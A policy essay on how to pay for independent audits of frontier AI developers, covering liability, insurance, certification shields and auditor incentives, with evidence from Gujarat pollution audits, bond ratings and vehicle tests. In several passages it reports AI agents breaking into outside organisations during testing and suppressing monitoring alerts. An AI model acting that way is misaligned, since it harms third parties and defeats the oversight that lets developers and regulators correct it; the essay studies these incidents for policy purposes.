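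Amodei had anticipated the problem. In his essay, he asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. The plaintiffs do not oppose asking for one, but Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026) notes that Trump had rejected the calls for regulation, so getting the government's help could be difficult.

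Sharing the cost of a test should be much easier to defend than a joint slowdown, because it does not limit what anyone sells. American law already favours joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must weigh the benefits of a joint research project against any harm to competition, and companies that notify the government within 90 days of signing their agreement risk only actual damages instead of triple damages. An agreement to hold back any model that fails the shared test would do the most for third parties, but it would be riskier because it does limit what companies sell. The question does not arise under the White House accord because each company hires its own auditor, but six companies may then each pay to develop much the same tests.

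### How far charities and governments fill the gap

Available funding could now pay for a fair number of audits. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a moderate audit at $1 million or more. At $1 million each, auditing ten developers once a year would cost $10 million annually. METR's new funding commitments alone could cover that for seven years, although METR has other plans for much of the money.

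Qualified people are scarcer than money. Barnes once wrote that fundraising partly limited METR's hiring, but according to Business Standard, she has since told Business Insider that the problem is talent, not money. METR had about 35 employees at the time and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic, so a single developer takes up the equivalent of about a sixth of that staff. AI companies often hire away the people who could audit them, as Kahn points out, so some of the extra money may just push up salaries.

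Donations cannot buy access either. METR could afford to examine more of OpenAI's training than OpenAI has agreed to show it. For risks that fall on outsiders, Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that a public body could negotiate access for assessors. This would also show the government whether anyone was examining the right risks.

Donors also decide which third parties benefit. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. That could matter to everyone, but it does little for a job applicant rejected by biased software. Charity also doesn't make developers pay for the risks they create. METR's donors in effect pay for assessments that some of the world's richest companies could easily afford, and in exchange the assessments are more independent.

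The money is not especially secure, because many donors support several organisations and much of the field could lose funding at once if a few of them changed their minds. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator, gives to both METR and AVERI, while Halcyon Futures and Sympatico Ventures back AVERI and the Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that supports AVERI, also gave Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*.

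Government funding can change too. DSIT described its budget figures as a guide and kept the right to move money away from work that was not delivering results. The government said in February 2026 that the Alignment Project would open a second round of grants, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. AISI's budget had been due to stay flat for years before the extra £120 million arrived, three months after the Hugging Face attack. Public concern about AI may have contributed to that increase, and a few years without a major incident could make another harder to get.

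## How liability and insurance could make third-party harm count

A court can make a developer pay people it has no contract with. The prospect of paying can give the developer a reason to buy audits even where no law requires them. In the earlier worked example, liability would raise the private share.

Pressure from liability often reaches the developer through an insurer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer wants $10 billion of liability cover for a year. An insurer that knows little about the developer's systems puts the chance of a full claim at 1% and charges $100 million, leaving aside its own costs and profit. If an audit and the resulting repairs convince the insurer that the chance is only 0.5%, the premium falls to $50 million. The developer will pay up to $50 million for the audit and repairs, even if no customer has asked for them. But if half the victims never sue,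 the insurer expects to pay half as much, and the audit saves only $25 million. A good audit lowers the premium only if the insurer can tell it from a bad one.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) analyzes accidents in which the injurer and victim have no contract with each other. The injurer spends x on precautions, and an accident that does harm h occurs with probability p(x). The best level of precaution for society minimizes x + p(x)h. An injurer who always has to pay for the harm faces these same costs and so chooses that level. Insurance does not change this if the insurer can observe x, because the premium is then p(x)h. If the insurer cannot observe x, full cover would leave the injurer little reason to take care, so insurers usually sell only partial cover, and injurers tend to take less care than they should. An audit is one way for the insurer to observe x.

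Under strict liability, injurers pay for the harm they cause no matter how careful they were. Courts mostly keep this rule for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives, and Porcaro's proposal to treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous would add AI to that group. The usual rule is negligence, under which injurers pay only if they took less care than the court thinks they should have. This gives a developer a strong reason to meet the court's standard but little reason to exceed it. If courts came to see an outside audit as part of reasonable care, developers would buy audits to protect themselves in court.

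A negligence rule can let AI developers run research that causes more expected harm than it is worth to them. Suppose a cyberattack test is worth $1.5 million to the developer and, even with every reasonable precaution, causes an expected $2 million of harm to outsiders. The developer would cancel the test under strict liability, but would go ahead under negligence because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Shavell gives research and development as an example of something courts would find hard to include in a standard of care.

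### Harm too large to pay for and victims who do not sue

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether the injurer would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

For the largest AI risks, the most serious problem with liability is that a developer may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that a developer's system causes $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the company has only $100 billion to lose, it is judgment-proof for the other $900 billion, meaning that a court could not collect it. The company therefore expects to pay at most $100 million a year, or 10% of the expected harm.

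The limit also affects which precautions the company values. An audit that would reduce the damage from $1 trillion to $200 billion is worth nothing to the company's shareholders, who lose $100 billion either way. They gain only from audits that make the catastrophe less likely or reduce the damage to below $100 billion.

Negligence liability can help a little here. Suppose meeting the courts' standard of care would cost this company $60 million a year and save it an expected $100 million in damages. The company will then meet the standard, even though it bears only a tenth of the harm. This works only if the company knows what the standard is. If meeting the standard cost $150 million, the company would do better to ignore it and risk bankruptcy.

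Liability also gives companies too little incentive to prevent harm when victims do not sue. A person who loses $5,000 to a fraudulent message probably cannot tell which chatbot wrote it, and a lawsuit would cost more than the loss. Courts could compensate by raising damages. Shavell shows that if injurers pay for only a fraction q of the harm they cause, setting damages at h/q for a harm of h restores the right incentive. The table applies this to a company with $100 billion to lose, using invented probabilities.

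| Harm | Chance that victims sue and win | Private share with ordinary damages | Private share if courts raise damages to h/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 fraud | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| $20 million break-in | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| $100 billion accident | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| $1 trillion catastrophe | 90% | 9% | 9% |
| $16 trillion catastrophe | 90% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Higher damages can make up for cases where nobody sues, but not for a defendant that doesn't have enough money to pay. The $16 trillion in the last row is the estimate Weil cites for what COVID-19 cost the United States. Even when the harm is small, a court can raise the damages only if somebody sues successfully, and two of the organisations that Claude models broke into had not noticed the break-ins.

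Liability and regulation are more evenly matched on knowledge. Developers understand their own systems better than officials do, which favours liability because it lets them choose the precautions. But governments may know more about some dangers, such as what a terrorist would still need to make a weapon. Running costs don't clearly favour either approach. Regulation costs money even when no one is harmed. Lawsuits cost money only after harm occurs, but Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

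Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that it is generally best to use liability and regulation together, because regulators know too little and injurers can escape paying. Frontier AI seems to have both problems.

### Lawsuits by people who never used the product

Courts have only begun to decide when an AI developer owes anything to people outside its contracts. The largest group of cases concerns a February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old ChatGPT user killed eight people and then herself. Seven families sued OpenAI in April, and 30 people who were at the school during the shooting sued in September, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Eight months before the attack, OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's account for planning gun violence.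 The company closed the account, but she opened another. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators wanted to alert the Canadian police and that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations or politics played any part.

No court has yet decided whether OpenAI had a duty to these victims. A therapist who learns that a patient plans to hurt someone may have a legal duty to act, but according to Lawfare, it is largely unresolved whether an AI company would have a similar duty. OpenAI wants the original seven cases moved to British Columbia. Canadian courts generally cap damages for pain and suffering, so the move could affect how much the company has to pay.

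The cases have already forced disclosure. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the release of the user's conversations with ChatGPT, except for narrow redactions that include advice on making weapons. OpenAI had wanted the conversations sealed. A developer would usually have far more control over what the public sees from a contracted audit.

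OpenAI is defending suits in Florida over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also denies that a chatbot company is liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

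Whether a chatbot is a product matters because product liability law, which does not apply to services, can let a victim win by showing that a design was defective. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide, a federal court in Florida allowed product claims about a chatbot's design to go ahead. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) expects this question to reach the appeal courts before 2030, along with whether chatbots are protected by free-speech law or by the federal statute that shields websites from liability for users' posts. Because the boy was a user, even a final ruling for his mother would leave open what a developer owes to people who don't use its chatbot.

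A Connecticut man killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions, and both of their estates sued OpenAI. OpenAI argued that the suits were duplicates, but in April a judge let the son's estate continue its case. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the judge reasoned that whether the chatbot encouraged harm to others is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm.

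A third party has already lost a defamation case against OpenAI, which he sued after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information about him. The court dismissed the claim, partly because the journalist had neither believed the answer nor published it. It also stressed that ChatGPT had warned users about possible errors, as Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports. Those warnings went to the journalist and were never seen by the man they were supposed to protect.

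Victims of fake sexual images have got further, at least procedurally. In January 2026 a woman sued xAI on behalf of a proposed class after its chatbot Grok altered a photograph of her and posted the result, which more than a hundred people saw. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that her claims include negligence, product liability and a failure to test Grok properly by red-teaming. In September a judge refused to pause the case or send it to Texas, according to *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* (Konnath, 2026). If she wins on the testing claim, other developers will have a reason to pay for tests that protect people shown in photographs as well as subscribers.

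But someone harmed as a third party may also have an account with the developer. When the commentator Ashley St. Clair sued in New York over sexual images that Grok had allegedly made of her, xAI sued her in Texas, claiming that her choice of court broke its terms of service. A Texas judge declined in October to dismiss xAI's suit (Clough, 2026, *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*). A developer with a billion users could try the same approach against a large share of the people its systems might harm.

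Another obstacle for companies like Hugging Face would be that negligence law usually compensates for injury to people and damage to property, but often not for purely financial losses such as the cost of investigating a break-in. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing, courts should award damages for economic and emotional injury, and should let victims put their case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. The second change would help outsiders most, since they rarely have access to training records or test results.

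Liability can also discourage a company from looking for problems, because checking leaves evidence that plaintiffs can use. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs rely heavily on the fact that OpenAI had flagged the account. A woman whose allegations appear in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) also relies heavily on what OpenAI had detected. She says that the company shut out her stalker for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, let him back in the next day, and later ignored her own warning. Courts can reduce this problem by treating failure to check as negligent in itself, but a developer's lawyers may still prefer an auditor who writes little down.

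### Lawsuits by states

A state can sue when the victims are too many, too poor or too reluctant to do so. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed in separate state courts on 14 October. Most of their allegations concern harm to users, especially children, but they also allege that ChatGPT helped people plan mass shootings. The states want changes to ChatGPT, penalties, damages and some of OpenAI's profits. They also want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). A court that granted this last request would be acting much like a regulator.

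California's suit of 16 November is the first by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. That makes it more important for third parties, because the state could sue without Hugging Face taking part. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed and exploitable environment, without proper oversight, according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In its public nuisance claim, the state asks the court to weigh possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users against the social value of unsafe testing. This is close to the economist's test because it counts everyone's losses.

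The size of the penalties would depend on how a court counted violations. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, IBTimes UK reports. If a court counted one violation for each of the 80 or so times OpenAI has said it lost control of agents, each of the two OpenAI companies named as defendants would owe about $200,000. If it counted one for each of a million misled consumers, each would owe $2.5 billion. A lawyer for OpenAI or an insurer has little basis for choosing between these figures. An order to give up profits or to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the penalties.

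According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint also uses OpenAI's own publications, including a report that its agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Such disclosures have helped other developers, but a company may publish fewer of them if it expects them to be used against it in a lawsuit. OpenAI promised to err on the side of transparency in its framework of 16 September, but it wrote that before California sued.

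A state also has its own interests. The L.A. Times reported that AI-related companies in California attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the boom helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued despite these benefits to the state. But the worst accidents could also harm people in other countries, who don't vote for California's attorney general.

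### Certificates that protect developers from lawsuits

Some proposals would protect developers from lawsuits if they pass an audit. California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from tort liability (the duty to compensate people for wrongful harm) if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the attorney general. The bill failed in the 2026 session. Fathom, the nonprofit that backed it, has turned a similar proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball into model legislation.

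Ball's version is narrower than a general immunity. Developers could opt in to annual audits by a licensed private body. Those that passed would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. They would still be liable if a model escaped from a test and defrauded strangers, so the shield would not have covered the Hugging Face attack. Ball compares misuse to telephone fraud, for which victims cannot sue the phone company. He also suggests the shield could weaken or disappear above some level of harm, such as $500 million.

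The phone comparison is partly right, since developers cannot foresee everything their customers will do. But a phone company cannot easily block fraudulent calls, while an AI developer can train a model to refuse some requests and can monitor for others. Customers also have the least reason to ask for safeguards against misuse, so shielding developers from liability for it would remove an incentive where the other private incentives are weakest.

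A liability shield would create a lot of demand for audits, but not necessarily for good ones. In the earlier worked example, a developer with a 10% private share spent $16.1 million a year on auditing and left $100 million of harm. If that share comes entirely from liability, and a certificate costing $5 million a year removes all of the liability, the developer will buy only the certificate and leave $303 million of harm. Weil objects to shields because they give developers a reason to do only what earns the shield, rather than reduce risk by any worthwhile means.

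A shield with a demanding standard could work better than liability alone. Without the shield, the same developer bears $26.1 million a year in auditing and damages, so it would accept a certificate that cost up to that amount, but no more. A certificate costing $26 million would leave only about $37 million of harm. The shield's value to third parties therefore depends on how strict the private body is, and developers can usually choose which body certifies them.

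Connecticut enacted a milder version in spring 2026. Its consumer-protection department can approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI companies, in a multi-year pilot. A certificate will help a company in court but won't fully protect it. In the worked example, a certificate that halved the developer's liability would leave a private share of 5%. The developer would keep auditing beyond the certificate's $5 million price, spending $9.2 million in total. The remaining harm would be $200 million, less than under a complete shield with the same weak standard but more than under ordinary liability.

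### Making developers buy insurance

Weil would keep developers fully liable and require them to buy insurance. The insurer would do the job that other proposals give to an independent verification organization (IVO). He thinks an IVO would be too lenient because the developer pays it and the IVO risks nothing if it is wrong, whereas an insurer that approves a dangerous developer has to pay the claims. The insurer could employ its own experts or hire outside evaluators, and it could make coverage conditional on the developer fixing the problems they find.

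The policy would run for a year and cover the developer as a whole, including research models that no customer uses. A new frontier training run would trigger a fresh assessment, as would capabilities beyond those already tested or a decision to publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. A developer whose systems were hard to examine would pay more. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, and it could do both without judging whether a model is safe.

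The requirement matters because a judgment-proof company would not buy this cover voluntarily. For example, a smaller developer might have $1 billion in assets and a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing $50 billion of harm. Full cover would cost it about $50 million a year, but without cover it expects to lose only $1 million a year. If the law makes it buy the cover, its share of the expected harm rises from 2% to 100%, and an audit that halves the risk becomes worth $25 million a year to it.

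For the largest harms the effect is much smaller. If the company with $100 billion had to carry $50 billion of cover against the $1 trillion catastrophe, the insurer would expect to pay $50 million a year and the company another $100 million. Together they would bear 15% of the expected harm, up from the 10% the company would bear without insurance.

Insurers have long checked dangerous technology. In the nineteenth century they set up steam boiler inspections. The testing company UL gained its authority while it answered to fire insurers, who paid for its mistakes. Aviation insurers have long made cover depend on the condition of the aircraft and the pilot's qualifications. Weil argues that insurers can price AI even though it is new, because they covered satellite launches before there was any record of losses. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 likewise led to insurance pools for nuclear reactors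 before any reactor had melted down.

Some of these examples are better evidence than others that insurance can protect third parties. A burnt building or an exploded boiler usually costs its owner a great deal, so owners had their own reasons to want insurance and inspection. Car insurance is closer to what Weil proposes because the compulsory part covers harm to other people, which he says is why insurers care about pedestrian safety. But many American states require only $25,000 of cover for each injured person, far less than a serious injury costs, and a legislature could also set the minimum for AI far below the cost of serious harm. Price-Anderson is a mixed precedent too, since it requires insurance but also limits the nuclear industry's total liability.

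### Whether insurers reduce risk or just charge for it

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the general case for insurers as safety regulators in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They argued that insurers collect data on accidents, charge careful customers less and refuse to cover careless ones, and that competition gives insurers a reason to do this well. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often lack both the ability and the incentive to make their customers much safer.

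The disagreement is partly about how insurers make money. An insurer that sets the right price can profit from a dangerous customer as well as a safe one. If it pays for research on preventing losses, its competitors can often use the results, so safety research is a public good among insurers as it is among developers. A customer that becomes safer may also switch insurers the next year, before the first insurer has recovered the cost of helping it. These problems would probably be worse in AI, where a thorough audit costs millions and there are few developers to insure.

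Tomei and colleagues are more hopeful and cite commercial property insurance. When premiums rose in areas prone to natural disasters, owners fitted new roofs and made other improvements to get better rates. Those owners were protecting their own buildings, though, and the insurer could easily inspect a roof.

Tomei and colleagues also regard cyber insurance as a crucial precedent. Insurers charge less for good security and refuse companies whose security is too weak, which the paper expects to make society safer as well. It gives no figures on whether insured companies have suffered fewer attacks. Insurers became much stricter after ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, and many began to require protections such as a second login step. Insurers can therefore change what companies do, but in this case they acted after heavy losses. For an AI catastrophe that has never happened, they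 might have no early losses to learn from.

The harm that cyber insurers cover also falls mostly on the policyholder, as when attackers lock its files. A second login step keeps intruders out of a developer's network but does nothing to stop the developer's own AI agents from getting into someone else's. An insurer would care about harm to others only if the victims were likely to sue the developer and win.

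Tomei and colleagues point out that many businesses build on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims from all of them at once. An AI insurer therefore can't rely, as a car insurer can, on most of its customers not having accidents on the same day, and it may respond by limiting cover instead of paying for better audits.

### What insurers cover in 2026

Businesses can already buy several kinds of AI insurance. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for losses from chatbot errors and invented answers. Some cyber insurers now cover fraud using faked voices or video, as well as security failures caused by AI. AIUC sells cover for AI agents alongside its certificate.

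Most of this insurance protects the company that buys or sells the system. A policy that pays when a model performs badly gives the insurer a reason to test performance, but little reason to test whether the model could help someone attack a hospital. Some of these policies also cover third-party claims, but Weil thinks the market is unlikely to cover the largest catastrophes without a legal requirement.

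Some insurers are also withdrawing cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adds the broadest one to a company's general liability policy no longer pays when generative AI injures people or damages property. The company still owes the damages, so a rich company has at least as much reason to be careful as before. But a small one may be unable to pay, and no insurer then has a reason to check its systems.

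Uncertain law also makes insurers cautious. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* calls court rulings on AI liability critically important for insurers deciding what risks to accept. Until courts settle whether a developer is liable to third parties such as a shooting victim or a hacked company, insurers have to guess how courts will rule as well as how the model will behave.

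### Catastrophes beyond any insurer

Weil accepts that premiums are a poor measure of extreme risks. An insurer that could not pay for a catastrophe is judgment-proof too, and has no more at stake than an auditor paid by the developer. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out. These measures bring back some of the need for expert officials that his proposal was meant to avoid.

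Weil argues that the precautions insurers pay for also make catastrophes less likely. This is plausible for rogue agents but less convincing for biological weapons, because testing whether a model gives dangerous laboratory advice may prevent few ordinary insurance claims.

One of his proposals for larger losses is that every frontier developer should pay a share if any of them causes a catastrophe. The Price-Anderson Act already does this for nuclear reactors. If six developers with $100 billion each joined such a scheme, victims of a $1 trillion catastrophe could receive up to $600 billion. The developer that caused it would still lose only $100 billion, so its own incentive to take care would not change. But if it had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing the catastrophe each year, its five rivals would together expect to lose $500 million a year, which would give them good reason to demand an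 audit of it.

Weil also proposes punishing near misses. If a developer's carelessness causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages to reflect the harm the developer risked. In the $1 trillion example, the developer leaves $900 million of expected harm a year unpaid. If near misses happened once every 20 years on average, punitive damages of $18 billion each time would make up the difference, and a company with $100 billion could pay them. Some American states forbid insurance against punitive damages, and where that applies the developer would have to pay them itself.

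Existing law makes awards on that scale unlikely. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation for the actual harm. For a near miss that did $20 million of damage, punitive damages would therefore usually be less than $200 million, about 1% of what the example requires. A court would also have to estimate how close the accident came to catastrophe. An outside audit could help with that estimate if the auditor had seen the system before the accident.

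## How the choice and payment of the auditor affect the result

An audit does nothing for third parties if the auditor plays down its findings. In most industries, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Under the White House accord, six AI companies will also choose their own auditors.

### Why an auditor might go easy on a client

Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor expects $5 million of future profit from one developer and then finds a serious fault in its systems. If the auditor reports the fault, there is a 40% chance that the developer will hire another auditor next time, an expected loss of $2 million. If the auditor leaves the fault out, there is a 5% chance that the omission is discovered and costs the auditor $20 million of business across all its clients, an expected loss of $1 million. The auditor therefore expects to lose less money by leaving the fault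 out.

An auditor that cares only about money will report a fault if dF < qV. Here d is the chance that the developer leaves after a bad report, F is the auditor's profit from that developer, q is the chance that somebody discovers a false report, and V is what the auditor would then lose. If V is $20 million and a regulator rechecks enough audits to raise q from 5% to 20%, the expected loss from hiding the fault rises from $1 million to $4 million, so reporting it is more profitable whenever dF is below $4 million. If the developer cannot replace the auditor, d is zero and reporting the fault costs the auditor nothing.

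Reputation, licences and liability all work by raising V, so they achieve little when q is close to zero. Customers soon notice if a certified model invents answers. But a flaw with a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of causing a catastrophe has only a 2% chance of causing one in 20 years. An auditor could miss or ignore it for a whole career without damaging its reputation. These pressures are weakest for rare disasters, where outsiders have the most to lose.

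Auditor liability has a further limit, because auditors too can lack the money to pay damages. METR's recent funding commitments total about $71 million, and an organisation of that size could pay almost none of the damages from a large accident.

Even an honest auditor can be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Assessors who work inside a developer for months learn far more than visitors do, but they also get to know the people they are judging.

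Some assessors, such as METR, take no money from developers but still depend on them for access, which a developer can withdraw as easily as a fee. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and AI companies in the absence of uniform rules.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's environmental regulator. Most of the factories were textile plants. The factories' smoke and waste water harm people who live nearby, most of whom have no contract with them.

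From 1996, Gujarat required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict because auditors needed a licence, which they could lose for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

Both the regulator and the plants thought the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, but the economists estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Some auditors evidently took no measurements.

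The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, the control group, continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233 plants, the economists changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- They had engineering colleges repeat 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
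- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to some control plants, which showed that the ordinary audits overstated compliance. Auditors had reported 84.5% of readings as within the legal limits, but the colleges found that only 55.7% were. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit, when the true figure was 59%. They reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, probably because such a reading attracts less attention than a very low one and can be made up without paying for a test.

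The new arrangement made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within a limit. The gap between reported and true compliance shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5.

Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at the same time and reported more violations at the plants where they had the new terms, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

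About six months after the last audits, the economists measured pollution at plants in both groups and found that it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new audits. For one common measure of water pollution, that is about 43 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit was 30. Nearly all the improvement was in water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty control plants account for part of the difference between the groups. Capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks the difference to 0.11 standard deviations.

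The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. Plants less than 50% over a limit faced closure or having their electricity cut off in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit. Plants seem to have cleaned up when an honest report was likely to lead to a severe penalty.

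The economists tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the regulator issued guidelines in 2015 requiring random assignment.

The plants received all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one mattered. The auditors' pollution readings jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that paying for accuracy had a separate effect. The economists doubt that higher pay would have done much without the rechecks, since auditors could have kept the extra money and carried on as before. They also warn that two years may be too short to tell whether auditors and the people who recheck their work would start to collude.

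The Gujarat reforms to pollution audits would be harder to copy for frontier AI because a second auditor cannot check the first one's results as easily. Two laboratories that test the same water should get similar numbers, but Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that AI evaluators often cannot tell whether their results will hold outside the exact conditions of the test. If a second auditor disagrees with the first, it may be unclear whether the first was lenient, unlucky or right. Rechecks would work best on the parts of an audit that another team can repeat, such as testing whether an agent can escape a particular test environment or checking whether staff completed the checks that a policy requires.

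Assigning auditors would also be harder in AI, because few organisations can assess a frontier developer and they specialise in different risks. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and any of them could do the job. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business, as it surely does in AI.

Gujarat also had a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. The White House accord has no penalties, so a more honest auditor could report faults to a board committee, but nobody could force the company to fix them. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that independent appointment and rechecks make reports more truthful, but weaker evidence that truthful reports would make a developer safer without someone to act on them.

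### Credit ratings and vehicle tests

A credit-rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. Between those dates, the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P to the same bonds. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

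Ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average. That lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved it $51,000 a year, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars. The effect is modest compared with the false reports in Gujarat, perhaps because investors would eventually notice if highly rated companies kept defaulting.

The higher ratings could also have been more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, and it interprets the rise in ratings as a sign of better information. A paying client may tell the agency more or give it the money for more thorough work. Similarly, an AI developer may show more to an auditor it trusts. But better information does not easily explain why the increase was concentrated where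 S&P had the most to gain.

The bond market, like AI auditing, has very few agencies that matter, and the small number of competitors evidently did not prevent leniency. The number of clients may matter as much. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors and found that their ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. A rating agency has thousands of clients and can afford to lose one, whereas an AI auditor with three developers as clients would lose a third of its business if one left.

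Competition makes the problem worse when clients want leniency. New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle exhaust systems and fixes the price of a test, so garages cannot compete by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 sites from 2007 to 2010. As in Gujarat, most of the people who breathe the fumes do not choose the tester.

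Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Only 7% of cars failed, so this amounts to roughly one more pass for every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed.

Garages have a good reason to be lenient, because drivers were 11% less likely to return the next year to a garage that had failed them. A garage that keeps a customer happy can also earn far more from repairs than from the test, which the state priced at $11 or about $27.

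Two comparisons suggest that competition for customers caused the leniency. Sites that tested only their own fleets, such as those of city governments and utilities, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition also had little effect on tests of luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch garages. New garages were the most lenient when they faced competition, presumably because they had few customers and needed more.

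The state supervised the garages. In 2010 it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 after nearly 7,000 audits and a number of complaints. The threat of losing a licence may have prevented worse cheating, but it did not remove the effect of competition.

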